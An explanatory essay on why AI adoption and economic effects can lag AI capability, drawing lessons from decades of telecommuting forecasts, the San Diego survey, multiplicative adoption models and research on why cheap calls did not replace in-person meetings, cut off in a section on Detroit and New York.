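# Why AI adoption can lag AI capability, and what telecommuting teaches about deployment timelines

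## Capability, adoption and economic effect

Forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are mostly about when machines will be able to do a job, rather than when they will be doing it or when the effect will show in the economy. It is easy to mistake a forecast of capability for a forecast of adoption, and forecasters have done so before. Telecommuting, which means working from home or a nearby centre instead of travelling to the usual workplace, was technically possible for decades before many people did it, and then it jumped in 2020.

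The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a think tank, sorts the leading views on AI and job disruption into three loose groups. It traces their differences to several separate unknowns, including how fast AI progresses, how quickly it spreads through the economy, how well it can replace human labour, and what it costs. Forecasters who agree about the speed of progress can still be decades apart on the other questions.

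### From capability to economic effect

*Capability* is what a technology can do in a test or demonstration, whether or not anyone uses it for that. For example, the 200 sales staff at a hypothetical company make 1,000 business trips a year. A video link could replace some of those trips if it lets two people in different cities see and hear each other and go through a contract line by line. It has that capability even if nobody at the company has ever used it.

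A test score can leave out much of what a buyer needs to know. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, the Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2026) considers an AI agent, a program that carries out a task over many steps, with an accuracy of 70%. The agent might succeed every time on 70% of tasks and fail on the rest, in which case a firm can give it the tasks it does well. Or it might fail unpredictably 30% of the time on any task, which makes it close to useless for unattended work. None of the agent benchmarks his group examined distinguished between these cases. Across about two years of models from three leading companies, the group found that accuracy rose steeply while reliability improved by only five or ten percentage points.

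*Exposure* is the share of tasks or jobs that a technology could technically perform or speed up. Suppose 600 of the company's 1,000 trips were for conversations that a video link could carry, and the other 400 required somebody to repair a machine or walk round a site. Exposure is then 60%. For AI, the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of around 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones. The estimate includes jobs that AI would help workers do as well as jobs it would do itself, so it is not a count of jobs at risk, though people often read such figures that way. It also doesn't predict when any of these jobs would be affected.

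*Adoption* is actual use, which can be measured by breadth or depth. Breadth is how many people or firms use the technology at all, and depth is how much of their work they use it for. If 150 of the 200 sales staff have held at least one customer meeting by video, breadth is 75%. If those meetings have replaced 90 trips out of 1,000, depth is 9%. Both figures are correct, so adoption can look high or low depending on which one is reported. The same gap appeared early in the spread of generative AI, which produces text and images. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan compares a breadth of about 40% of US adults with a depth of between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

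*Deployment* is adoption in regular production, beyond trials and pilots. A sales team that tries video meetings for a month has adopted them in a small way. The company has deployed them once it makes video the default for quarterly reviews and cuts the travel budget to match. Writers on AI often use the word differently. When Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion", they use "deployment" to mean releasing a capability in a product, which takes almost no time for a chatbot. People can have access to a capability for a long time without using it. Their example is the "thinking" models in ChatGPT, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of users used them on any given day.

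*Economic effect* is the change in output, productivity, wages or employment that adoption brings. At $1,500 a trip, the 90 cancelled trips save the company $135,000, and the staff save the hours they would have spent in airports. Any orders lost because a customer wanted to meet in person would offset some of that gain. National statistics would show an even smaller gain at first, because the company's saving is a lost sale for an airline and a hotel, and total output rises only when those businesses put the seats and rooms to other use.

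The size of the effect also depends on whether the technology is a *substitute*, which lowers demand for the thing it is compared with, or a *complement*, which raises it. For each of the 90 cancelled trips, the video link was a substitute for travel. If the sales staff also use it to approach customers who were once too distant or too small to be worth a flight, and 120 of these conversations lead to a visit, the company makes 1,030 trips a year, more than before it had the link. Research reviewed by Bengio and colleagues found a similar pattern in online freelance work after the release of ChatGPT. Demand fell sharply for skills that AI could replace, such as writing and translation, and rose by 24% for machine-learning programming.

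Timing is harder to judge for a *general-purpose technology*, meaning one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that leads to further inventions. Electricity is the standard example, and most writers on both sides of the AI debate place AI in the same category or a higher one. Such a technology has no single arrival date. Video links, for example, reach sales departments, courtrooms and clinics at different times, and people in each have to work out what to use them for.

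Adoption of a technology for any one use usually follows an S-shaped *diffusion curve*. Adoption rises slowly while the product is expensive and few people know anyone who has it, speeds up as prices fall and satisfied users persuade others, and levels off near a ceiling, where the people still without the product have little to gain from it. These curves look much alike near the start, so a year or two of early figures is weak evidence of how steep the middle will be or where the ceiling lies.

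### Where forecasts go wrong

Recent forecasts of when AI would reach a given capability have mostly been too late, some by a very wide margin. Benjamin Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) cites a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers. Their median estimate was that AI would solve an open mathematical problem comparable to the seven Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar award, in about 2054. Todd writes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, though formal validation could take several years. Forecasters have done much better over short horizons and on well-defined tests. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast for FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, was 40% by the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. But on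 Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, the median forecast was 20 points too low.

A forecaster can correctly predict when a technology will become available but misjudge the *adoption lag*, the time between its becoming available and its use by a given person, firm or country. Someone who foresaw the video link perfectly but assumed that companies would cancel their flights within a year made this mistake. The lag can also be shorter than expected. Most forecasters on the panel that Todd joined thought that AI would assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, but the figure was 5.7%. It is hard to say how much of that error came from misjudging the lag, because the models also improved faster than the panel expected, and better models attract more use.

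Forecasts of AI's economic effect can get even the direction wrong. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks behind modern AI, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outdo them. The Mayo Clinic, a leading American hospital, now uses more than 250 AI models, most of them in radiology, and according to Prospect (2025) it has 55% more radiologists than when Hinton spoke. Hinton has since withdrawn the prediction. One rich hospital is weak evidence, but Narayanan reports that employment in radiology has grown more widely too, and that radiologists have adopted AI with enthusiasm. Slow adoption therefore can't explain the error. Part of Narayanan's explanation is that doctors order more scans when scans become faster and cheaper.

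These errors can cancel, in which case better information about the technology alone can make the forecast of its use worse. A forecaster might expect a capability in 2034 and widespread use five years later, in 2039. If the capability arrives in 2027 but takes twelve years to spread, the 2039 forecast is still right. But if the forecaster corrects the capability date in 2027 and keeps the five-year lag, the new forecast for widespread use is 2032, which is seven years too early.

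One person's forecasts can also be too low on one measure and too high on another, so it means little to call AI forecasts too high or too low without specifying the measure. Todd expected AI to reach 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, and it had reached 94% by September. But his median forecast for the revenue of the leading AI companies, $225 billion a year by the end of 2026, may prove too high. Like most other forecasters, he expected no large effect on gross domestic product (GDP) or employment by now, and none has appeared. Accuracy also varied within a 2021 essay by the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo on what 2026 would look like. Narayanan and Kapoor call its predictions about the technology eerily accurate but say that those about social impact mostly got even the direction wrong, which Kokotajlo has conceded.

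### Two readings of AI

One view is that adoption always trails capability, and that AI will be no exception. Its fullest statement is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The essay separates the invention of new AI methods from the building of products and from their adoption, argues that different factors limit the speed of each step, and puts the large economic effects decades away. The title misleads some readers, because the essay's claim is about how quickly AI will transform the economy, not how much. The two computer scientists compare AI with electricity, and Narayanan expects a transformation on the scale of the industrial revolution.

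The obstacles they describe lie outside the laboratory. Firms have to connect AI to their existing systems. Much of what doctors and lawyers know has never been written down in a form that a model could learn from, and regulations forbid some uses, often for good reasons. A better model would not remove these obstacles. Institutions can also keep using outdated technology at great cost, as air traffic control has done with mid-twentieth-century systems. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) makes the same argument for a period of much stronger models, saying that the pace of human and organisational change will hold back the transformation more than the pace of AI progress. AI may speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials still take years. In *When will average people feel AI's impact?*, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert (2026) thinks the whole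 process could take a century, and that fewer than five years of it have passed.

The opposing view is that AI has already exceeded expectations and may remove the obstacles to its own adoption. The Carnegie Endowment notes that some researchers predict AI systems that work as "drop-in remote workers". Employers would need to reorganise little to use such a system. They would open an account for it, as for a new colleague working from home, and send it assignments through the same email and shared files. If it could also connect systems, write down what experts know and check results, several of the obstacles on Narayanan and Kapoor's list would become tasks for AI.

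In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous commentator theahura (2026) goes further. Theahura knows of no good reason why AI could not do any particular thing that a person can do, including managing other AIs. If AI lacks a skill, theahura argues, a company can pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. Theahura also argues that past technologies are no guide to AI adoption, because none of them could install itself. The forecasting record gives this view some support. Todd found that the panel's superforecasters, people with a strong record in predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to earn a combined $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Revenue on that scale means that customers are paying to use AI, but it does not show whether they have reorganised their work or whether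 AI did any of the reorganising.

According to theahura, the whole dispute depends on whether AI will eventually cover the full range of human ability. Bengio and colleagues similarly find that many disagreements among economists stem from different assumptions about whether AI will come to do nearly all valuable work more cheaply than people. Narayanan and Kapoor would not accept that this settles the timing. A more able researcher cannot shorten a trial that has to follow patients for five years, and a legislature may keep a rule because voters want it. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that their thesis could be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI reaches recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors.

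The weak economic effects so far are consistent with both views. Narayanan and Kapoor expected the world of 2027 to look much like that of 2025. Todd saw a significant chance of human-level AI by 2030, but he also expected most of the economy to carry on as normal for a while. Adoption can start slowly whether it ends up taking eight years or forty. A better test is whether the time from a new capability to its regular use gets shorter as the models improve.

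## Forecasts of telecommuting and what became of them

Predictions that telecommunications would replace commuting are older than the personal computer. In 1964 the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke coined the motto "Don't commute—communicate!" He expected that people would be able to use almost any executive or administrative skill, and even physical skills, from anywhere. According to The New Republic, he said the city could disintegrate by 2000 if people took the motto to heart.

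Jack Nilles, a former NASA engineer exasperated by Los Angeles traffic, ran the first formal trial nine years later and coined the word "telecommuting" to describe it. With a grant from the National Science Foundation, his team at the University of Southern California worked with the local division of a national insurance company. Staff travelled to offices closer to their homes, rather than working at home, and telecommunications links connected them to the rest of the company. *Commentary*, a chapter Nilles wrote in the 1980s, reports that the productivity of clerical workers and underwriters rose by 15% and that staff turnover fell from 33% to zero. He concedes that some of the gain in such trials may come from the attention participants receive.

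The company still dropped the programme. Before the trial, the researchers had listed many possible problems, including a sharp fall in output and unhappy staff. Nilles recalls in *The Original Report* that none of them occurred. But the company's president thought the idea too radical to continue once the research ended. About thirty years later, the company was offering telecommuting again.

Norman Macrae, a journalist at *The Economist*, correctly predicted the technology but not how companies would use it. In 1975 he foresaw that computers would take over business and then enter almost every American home, according to Pacific Standard's *The Economics of the Office*. He reasoned that once colleagues could exchange instant messages and video calls, companies would notice how much cheaper remote staff were and give up their offices. He expected America to then lead the world towards the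 end of the urban age. Instead, by the time the Pacific Standard article appeared, the average American commute had grown by about 20% since 1980, to more than 26 minutes each way.

The best-known image of the telecommuting future is the "electronic cottage" from the futurist Alvin Toffler's *The Third Wave* (1980), a home where families would work together around a computer terminal. Toffler expected millions of jobs to move into such homes. He wrote that if 10 to 20% of the workforce made the move over the next 20 to 30 years, the economy, cities, families and politics would change almost beyond recognition.

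Later forecasters were bolder. In 1989 the management writer Peter Drucker predicted that within 20 years nobody in the developed world outside Japan would still commute to a downtown office tower. In 1999 the statistician Norman Nie expected at least a quarter of the American workforce to be telecommuters or home office workers by 2005. Mokhtarian, Salomon and Choo (2005), in *Measuring the measurable*, quote both predictions and give several reasons why such forecasts run high. Some forecasters benefit from a large number. Journalists prefer to report new trends rather than stable habits. Journalists and academics can also do much of their own work anywhere, so they tend to assume other people can too. And a figure starts to sound like fact when enough people repeat it.

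### The 1993 government forecast

The U.S. Department of Transportation published *Transportation Implications of Telecommuting* (1993) to give Congress an official estimate of how telecommuting might affect traffic, energy use and air quality. The department defined telecommuters as employees who, during normal business hours, worked at home or at a site that shortened their commute. This excluded the self-employed and anyone who only took work home in the evening. About 38 million Americans did some work at home in 1992, but only 2 million of them met this definition.

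| | 1992 | 1997 | 2002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Telecommuters (millions) | 2.0 | 3.1–6.2 | 7.5–15.0 |
| Share of labour force | 1.6% | 2.3–4.6% | 5.2–10.4% |
| Average days a week | 1–2 | 2–3 | 3–4 |
| Share of telecommuters at telework centres | 1% | 26% | 50% |

A telework centre is a shared or company-owned office near workers' homes, like the ones in Nilles's trial. The department expected half of all telecommuters to use one by 2002.

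The forecast started from the number of "information workers", people whose jobs consist mainly of creating, processing or distributing information. The department put them at 56% of the workforce and expected that share to reach 59% by 2002. It also had some precedents for rapid adoption. The number of personal computers in American workplaces had grown about sixteenfold between 1981 and 1988. In one annual survey, the number of employees who telecommuted in their regular job had risen from 0.44 million to 2.36 million in two years.

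The department based its forecast on figures from Nilles. He expected telecommuting to grow very fast in the early 1990s and then by about 10% a year until 2010, approaching a ceiling of 60 to 70% of information workers in 2030. He projected 15 million telecommuters in 2002, which meant average growth of 22% a year for a decade. The department thought this might be unrealistic, so it added a lower bound of half his figures. Both Nilles and the department stressed how uncertain the forecast was.

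The department also knew why the number might be much lower. It listed seven conditions a person must meet to telecommute from home. The job has to suit remote work, at least in part, and the employee has to be able to work with little supervision. Both the firm and the employee's own manager have to accept and support telecommuting. The employee has to be comfortable with its effects on working habits, social life and career prospects. The home needs a suitable space and some hours free of distraction, and the technology has to be adequate and affordable. The department wrote that each condition would filter out some potential telecommuters and that the combined effect was likely to be substantial. It did not estimate how many people would fail any of the conditions, and it used none of them to calculate the range.

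Even if most information workers met each of the seven conditions, far fewer might have met all of them. Suppose that the same share meets each condition, and that meeting one makes nobody more likely to meet another. If 80% meet each, only 21% (0.8 to the seventh power) meet all seven. To reach Nilles's ceiling of 60 to 70%, between 93% and 95% would have to meet each condition. In practice the conditions overlap, because a manager is more likely to approve when the job suits remote work, so more workers would meet all seven than this calculation suggests. But reaching the ceiling still required that no single condition exclude many people.

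The department was least worried about technology. It judged existing telecommunications services adequate for most telecommuting and found no insurmountable barrier of any kind.

### How many people telecommuted

Whether the forecast came true depends on who counts as a telecommuter. The most generous regular count came from a series of market research surveys, which included anyone who worked at home during business hours at least one day a month. In 1997 the surveys found 11.1 million telecommuters, while the department had forecast 3.1 to 6.2 million for that year, so halfway through the decade the forecast looked far too low. On the same basis, Mokhtarian and colleagues put telecommuters at 10 to 12% of the workforce in 1998.

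Growth then seems to have stalled. Mokhtarian and colleagues combined the market research figures with later surveys by a trade association and concluded that the number of telecommuters had stayed around 10 to 11 million from 1997 to 2001. That is still within the department's range of 7.5 to 15 million for 2002. But even these figures probably include people who did not give up a commute. The 1998 survey, for example, found 15.7 million telecommuters, but 4.3 million of them were part-time workers with informal arrangements, mostly retirees and homemakers earning extra income.

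Two government surveys with stricter definitions gave much smaller numbers. The American Housing Survey counted people who had worked at home instead of travelling to work on at least one day of the previous week, and found 5.7 million in 1997 and 5.6 million in 1999. The Current Population Survey counted employees with a formal arrangement to work at home for pay, and found 3.6 million in 1997 and 3.4 million in 2001. The highest estimate for 1997 was therefore three times the lowest. Like the generous count, the strict counts show that growth had stopped, but their totals are well below the department's range for 2002.

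The forecast was even less accurate for days worked at home, which matter more than the number of people for traffic and air quality. The department expected 7.5 to 15 million people to telecommute three or four days a week by 2002, or 22.5 to 60 million days a week in total. Eight studies that Mokhtarian and a colleague had reviewed earlier averaged 1.2 days a week. At that rate, 10 to 11 million telecommuters account for only 12 or 13 million days. The American Housing Survey found fewer telecommuters but a higher frequency, about 3.3 or 3.4 days a week, which implies about 19 million days. Both totals are below the forecast's minimum, even though the more generous head count, 10 to 11 million, was near the middle of the range forecast for people.

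Much of the error in forecasting how often people would telecommute may have come from telework centres. The department expected people to use a centre more often than they would work at home, perhaps almost full time, because a centre offers a proper office. Its forecast implied that between 3.8 and 7.5 million people would work at centres in 2002. By the late 1990s the actual number was probably in the hundreds, according to Mokhtarian and colleagues. Nilles had written in the 1980s that probably fewer than 10% of telecommuters would work at home full time.

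The longest consistent record comes from the US census and its annual successor survey, which ask how people usually got to work in the previous week. This measure leaves out people who work at home only one or two days a week, but it includes the self-employed. *The Adoption and Travel Impacts of Teleworking* (Mokhtarian 2020) reports that the share working at home by this measure was 2.3% in 1980 and 5.3% in 2018. The share thus passed the bottom of the department's forecast range for 2002 about sixteen years late, and only because it included self-employed people, whom the department had left out.

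The department had expected telecommuting to spread first in places with bad traffic and strict air-quality rules, and it named Los Angeles as the leading example. But the share of Californians working mainly at home rose from just under 2% in 1980 to 6% before the pandemic, similar to the national trend, according to *The Future of Working Away from Work*, a policy brief from the University of California Institute of Transportation Studies.

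Definitions matter just as much within a single survey. Mokhtarian's 2020 talk includes American Time Use Survey figures for 2017 and 2018, which cover employees in their main job and exclude the self-employed.

| What counts as telecommuting | Share of US employees |
|---|---|
| Ever working at home, including evenings | 25% |
| Ever working a day entirely at home | 15% |
| Working entirely at home at least once a week | 8% |
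| Working entirely at home on an average weekday | 5% |
| Working entirely at home five or more days a week | 2% |

About 15% of employees worked from home on some days, and they averaged 1.7 such days in a five-day week, so about 5% worked from home on an average weekday.

### What stopped people in San Diego

Low adoption might simply mean that few people wanted to telecommute. Mokhtarian and Salomon (1996) tested this in *Modeling the Choice of Telecommuting 2* by surveying employees of the City of San Diego, which had run a telecommuting programme since 1990. In December 1992 they sent a questionnaire to every regular employee in six departments and received 628 usable replies.

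The survey asked people how much they would like to telecommute if nothing about their work prevented it. About 88% wanted to work from home at least some of the time, but only 13% were doing so. Mokhtarian and Salomon then looked for obstacles that would rule it out altogether. They found that 4% of the sample had never heard of telecommuting, 44% had unsuitable jobs and 51% had unwilling managers. The last group included people who had never asked but believed their manager would refuse. Nilles had warned in the 1980s that fears about telecommuting might affect its growth more than the realities did.

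At least one of the three obstacles applied to 68% of the sample. Mokhtarian and Salomon treated telecommuting as possible for the rest, and sorted the employees by whether they could telecommute, whether they wanted to, and whether they did.

| Group | Employees | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Could, wanted to and did | 68 | 11% |
| Could and wanted to, but did not | 116 | 18% |
| Could, but did not want to | 19 | 3% |
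| Wanted to, but could not | 355 | 57% |
| Neither could nor wanted to | 56 | 9% |
| Telecommuted despite a reported obstacle | 14 | 2% |

For by far the largest group, telecommuting was what Mokhtarian and Salomon call a "preferred impossible alternative". The 14 people in the last row gave inconsistent answers. Some may have been explaining why they telecommuted less often than they wanted, and others may have been telecommuting without telling their manager.

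Many employees faced more than one obstacle, so removing one would not have made telecommuting possible for everyone it affected. Although 51% had an unwilling manager, this was the only one of the three obstacles for just 23%, so persuading every manager in the city would have made telecommuting newly possible only for that 23%. Only a third of the employees who already could telecommute did so. If the newly permitted employees had done so at the same rate, the share telecommuting would have risen by about eight percentage points.

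Weaker obstacles also add up. Of the 116 people who could telecommute and wanted to but did not, 28% said their main reason was a lack of resources, and 21% said they had never really thought about it. Another 13% said nobody had offered it to them or discussed it with them, 12% said the disadvantages outweighed the advantages, and 8% said it would cost them too much.

The survey also undermines the starting point of the 1993 forecast. Most of the sample were professional, technical or clerical staff, whom the department counted as information workers, yet 44% of the sample said their jobs were unsuitable for telecommuting, at least for the time being. Mokhtarian and Salomon concluded that counting information workers could seriously overestimate the potential for telecommuting.

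These percentages don't represent the American workforce, or even the whole city government. Mokhtarian and Salomon chose six of the city's 27 departments because they had many telecommuters or many suitable jobs, and excluded most departments with location-bound work, such as police and fire. Only 44% of the people who received the questionnaire returned a usable response, and people with no interest in telecommuting were probably the least likely to reply. The question about preferences was also hypothetical, and because telecommuting was new, people may have expected to like it more than they would have.

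Mokhtarian and Salomon also considered the worst case, in which nobody who failed to reply wanted to telecommute. The share who wanted to telecommute then falls from 88% to 39%, and the share who did so falls from 13% to 5.8%. The share who wanted to but couldn't falls from 57% to 25%, which is still most of those who wanted to. The gap between wanting to telecommute and doing so therefore exists even in the worst case, but its exact size is very uncertain. Mokhtarian and Salomon judged that telecommuting was possible for at most a quarter of the whole workforce.

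### Multiplying the filters

Each filter acts on the people whom the earlier ones let through, so a forecaster can multiply their effects. Mokhtarian (1998), in *A Synthetic Approach to Estimating the Impacts of Telecommuting on Travel*, proposed a model of this kind. In simplified form, it can be written in three lines:

*T* = *C* × *W* × *A*

*D* = *T* × *f* ÷ 5

*V* = *D* × *m*

In the San Diego sample, 32% of workers could telecommute, 91% of those who could wanted to, and 37% of those who both could and wanted to actually did. Multiplying these three shares gives the share of all workers who telecommuted, which was 11%.

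*D* is the share of all workers who telecommute on a given working day, and *f* is the average number of days a week that telecommuters do it. *V* is the share of all household driving that telecommuting saves. The last factor, *m*, is the ratio of the driving that one telecommuter avoids in a day to the average household driving per worker.

Mokhtarian's base case for the whole workforce had 6.1% of workers telecommuting. They did so about 1.2 days a week, so about 1.5% telecommuted on any given workday (0.061 × 1.2 ÷ 5). She estimated that this eliminated at most 1% of household vehicle miles, which implies that *m* was at most about two thirds, because households also drive for other reasons, such as shopping. The percentage reduction in household driving was therefore at most about a sixth of the percentage of workers who telecommuted.

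Errors in the separate factors multiply too. If a forecaster sets each of the five factors 25% too high, the estimate of miles saved will be about three times the correct figure, even though no single assumption looks unreasonable. Errors compound in the same way when a forecast of AI adoption multiplies several factors.

The factors can also change as adoption spreads. In San Diego, employees who wanted to telecommute lived an average of 13.2 miles from work, compared with 10.4 miles for those who did not. If people with long commutes adopt telecommuting first, each later telecommuter saves fewer miles. Telecommuters may also make new trips in the time they save. Mokhtarian therefore expected the total effect on travel to stay roughly flat even if the number of telecommuters grew considerably.

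A complete forecast would also need to allow for people who stop telecommuting. In one study of 274 telework centre users, half had stopped within nine months. Across three two-year pilot projects with 773 participants, 60 to 70% were still telecommuting at the end. A count of everyone who has ever joined a programme will therefore overstate how many people telecommute at any one time. In a 2020 talk, Mokhtarian attributed the losses more to constraints than to changes in preference.

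The share of people who can telecommute is the factor that forecasters most often estimate, and it depends heavily on what "can" means. The economists Dingel and Neiman estimated in 2020 that 37% of US jobs could be done entirely at home, a figure that Mokhtarian compares with several others. This figure measures exposure, because it considers only the tasks in the job. In surveys about permission or eligibility, the share was lower, at 29% in one and 18% in another, and only 7% of workers had a "flexible workplace" as a formal benefit. About 5% of employees worked entirely at home on an average weekday before the pandemic, so exposure was roughly seven times actual use.

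The gap between the number of people who could work from home and the number who did has narrowed since the jump in 2020. *Teleworking in the US* (Mokhtarian, 2025) reports national survey data from 2025 in which a third of the people who could work from home did not. In San Diego the share had been two thirds, though a survey of one employer and a national survey are only roughly comparable. About 39% of full-time employees now work at home on at least some days. If information workers stay at 59% of the workforce, Nilles's ceiling for 2030 implies 35 to 41%. His long-range forecast may therefore turn out to be right, though it missed badly for most of the period in between and was helped by a pandemic he could not have predicted.

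Part of the remaining gap is due to people who could work from home but choose not to. Nobody knows how many there are. In a San Diego survey, only 14% of those who could telecommute but weren't doing so said they didn't want to. Mokhtarian thinks the true share was higher, because uninterested people were less likely to respond. In 2025, workers able to work from home wanted an average of 2.9 days a week at home and got 2.3. Mokhtarian attributes most of that difference to employers.

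## Why cheap communication did not replace meeting in person

Some employers may resist working from home out of habit or mistrust, but a firm also has good reason to want its staff in one place if they learn from each other there. Early forecasters were right that telecommunications would become cheap, but they also assumed it could carry most of what people in an office exchanged. *Did the Death of Distance Hurt Detroit and Help New York?* (Glaeser and Ponzetto, 2010) reports that the real price of a three-minute call from New York to London fell by more than 99% between 1930 and 2000. Yet people kept travelling to meet each other and paying high rents to live and work in large cities.

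### What people gain from being close

*Agglomeration* is the concentration of people and firms in one place, and economists call the resulting gain in productivity an agglomeration economy. *The Economics of Urban Density* (Duranton and Puga, 2020) sorts the sources of this gain into sharing, matching and learning. An engineer who designs medical devices can benefit from all three by moving from a small town to Boston. She can use a testing laboratory that stays in business because dozens of firms share it. She can choose among several employers who need her skill, so she is more likely to find a good match. And she can learn from a friend at another company how his team solved a problem she has just run into.

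The usual estimate of the gain is an elasticity of 0.04, which means that a city twice as dense is about 2.8% more productive, and a city ten times as dense is about 10% more productive. Part of this gap might exist because able people prefer dense cities, so researchers also follow the same workers as they move. One such study, which Duranton and Puga review, found that workers get about half of the gain as soon as they take a job in a denser city. The other half builds up as they gain experience there, and they keep it when they leave, which suggests that they learned something in the city.

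The 0.04 includes the benefits of the shared laboratory and the better choice of employers as well as those of meeting in person. Duranton and Puga consider the evidence on each source much less solid than the evidence on the total. French survey data, for example, linked dense cities to more communication between firms, and more communication to higher wages, but gave little evidence that density increases face-to-face contact.

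There are still good reasons to think that meeting in person does things a call does badly. Storper and Venables (2004), in *Buzz*, list four functions of face-to-face contact:

- It is an efficient way to communicate. A speaker who sees a puzzled look can start the explanation again at once.
- It can help solve incentive problems. People may find it easier to judge whether a partner is reliable, and harder to let that partner down.
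- It helps people socialise and learn, including from conversations they did not plan.
- It motivates people psychologically, as when somebody prepares harder for a presentation in front of colleagues.

Storper and Venables argue that meeting in person matters most when information is incomplete, changes quickly and is hard to write down, as in much creative work. An insurance clerk who processes standard forms needs it less than a team designing a new product does.

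### How cheaper calls can lead to more meetings

Cheaper calls should replace some meetings, even if a call is a poor replacement for a meeting, but the total number of meetings might still rise. *Information Technology and the Future of Cities* (Gaspar and Glaeser, 1996) shows why, using a model in which people choose how many relationships to have as well as how to conduct each one. *Agglomeration Economies in Transition* (Ponzetto, 2012) sets out the argument in steps.

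1. Each person has a project to do alone and knows what it would pay. They can give it up to try a partnership, whose value they don't yet know.
2. The partners find out how productive their partnership is. Call this α.
3. They drop the partnership, conduct it by telephone or conduct it in person. An hour in person achieves more than an hour on the telephone, but meeting also has a fixed cost in travel time.
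4. They decide how many hours to put in.

How partners communicate depends on α, the productivity of their partnership. They drop the least productive partnerships, run the middling ones by telephone, and meet in person for the most productive ones, where they will work together for enough hours to justify the trip.

If the telephone gets better or cheaper, some partnerships that were only just worth a trip move to the telephone, as forecasters of telecommuting expected. But partnerships also become more attractive overall, so more people give up working alone to try one. Some of these new partnerships turn out to be valuable enough to need meetings.

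Suppose a hypothetical consultant has 10 working contacts and meets all of them in person because calls are expensive. When calls become cheap, she can keep up with 20 contacts. If she meets 60% of them in person, she meets 12 people instead of 10, even though she deals with the other eight entirely by telephone. If she met fewer than half of them, she would meet fewer people than before.

| Share of the 20 relationships that involve meeting | People she meets | Change from 10 |
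|---|---|---|
| 80% | 16 | +6 |
| 60% | 12 | +2 |
| 50% | 10 | 0 |
| 40% | 8 | −2 |

The break-even share is the old number of in-person relationships divided by the new total number of relationships, here 10 ÷ 20, or 50%. If cheap calls had raised her total to only 15, two thirds of her relationships would have to involve meeting to keep the in-person number at 10. With a total of 40, a quarter would be enough.

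Hours spent in meetings can rise even when someone meets fewer people. The relationships that move to the telephone are the ones that took the least time in person, so the average time spent on each of the rest goes up. If the consultant used to meet ten people for five hours a month each and now meets nine for six hours each, her total rises from 50 hours to 54.

In the model, meetings can either rise or fall. They rise if many people working alone were close to choosing a partnership, and few partnerships were close to switching from meeting to telephoning. The model assumes that an hour in person always achieves more than an hour on the telephone. *Ubiquitous digital technologies and spatial structure; an update* (Tranos and Ioannides, 2021) points out that the prediction would reverse without this assumption.

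A simple version of the model shows how much depends on the size of that advantage. Let *i* be the amount of joint work the partners do, and suppose it is worth 2α√*i*, so that each extra unit adds less than the one before. Meeting in person then pays only if

α > *c* × √(*t* ÷ (*F* − *P*))

where *c* is the value of an hour of the partners' time, *t* is the travel time, and *F* and *P* are the amounts of joint work they get done in an hour in person and an hour on the telephone. Set *c* and *F* to 1 and *t* to two hours. If an hour on the telephone achieves half as much as an hour in person, partners meet when α is above 2. If it achieves seven eighths as much, they meet only when α is above 4. As *P* approaches *F* the threshold rises without limit, and eventually nobody travels. A steadily improving telephone could therefore increase meetings for decades, while it is mainly creating relationships,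 and reduce them later.

In the model, cities make meetings easier to get to because people are a short trip apart. Better telephones make cities more attractive if they lead to more meetings, but may shrink cities if they lead to fewer.

### Complement or weak substitute

Gaspar and Glaeser cautiously concluded from their evidence that better telephones may increase the demand for cities and meetings, or at least do little to reduce it. Cuberes (2013), in *Are Internet and Face-to-Face Contacts Substitutes or Complements?*, describes two of the studies they used, both about who calls whom. In the United States in the mid-1970s, more than 40% of telephone calls went to places within two miles, and more than 75% to places within six. In Japan, people in different prefectures made fewer and shorter calls to each other the further apart they were, after adjusting for population and income. People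 evidently telephone those they can also easily meet. But neighbours have more in common and more to arrange than people who live far apart, so they would call each other often even if every call replaced a visit.

Ponzetto's summary also includes two trends. Business travel has grown faster than GDP since 1970, and the number of economics papers with several authors has grown, including papers whose authors share a university or city. These trends are hard to reconcile with strong substitution of calls for meetings, but they are compatible with weak substitution. Suppose that economic growth would have raised the number of business trips by 50%, and that cheap calls replaced 5% of them. Travel would still rise by more than 42%. Showing that calls complement meetings would require evidence that people meet more than they would have if calls had stayed expensive, which these figures do not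 provide.

Cuberes tested the question using internet traffic between pairs of cities on 70 of the world's busiest routes in 2008. Traffic fell sharply with distance, which he takes as a sign that online communication and meeting in person are complements. The objection about neighbours applies here too, although he controls for shared language and several other links. Much internet traffic also isn't contact between people. For example, a search in Tokyo can reach a server in California. A Canadian study that Cuberes cites found that heavy internet users spent less time in person with family and friends who lived nearby, which suggests substitution instead.

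Early users of a technology can also give a misleading picture of its later effects. In the Boston Fed's *Perspective on Cities and Communications Technology* (1997), the economist Jed Kolko reported that e-mail was most common in the largest American cities, even after he allowed for education, as if e-mail and cities were complements. But between 1985 and 1993, the industries that used e-mail most had been moving jobs from the largest cities to smaller ones, though not to the countryside. Kolko suggested that any new product spreads first in cities, where people hear about it from each other, even if it later weakens the cities' advantage.

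### Why Detroit declined and New York recovered

Glaeser and Ponzetto propose that falling communication and transport costs helped New York and hurt Detroit. In 1977, pay per worker was slightly higher in Wayne County, which contains Detroit, than in Manhattan. By 2002, Wayne County's pay was less than 60% of Manhattan's.

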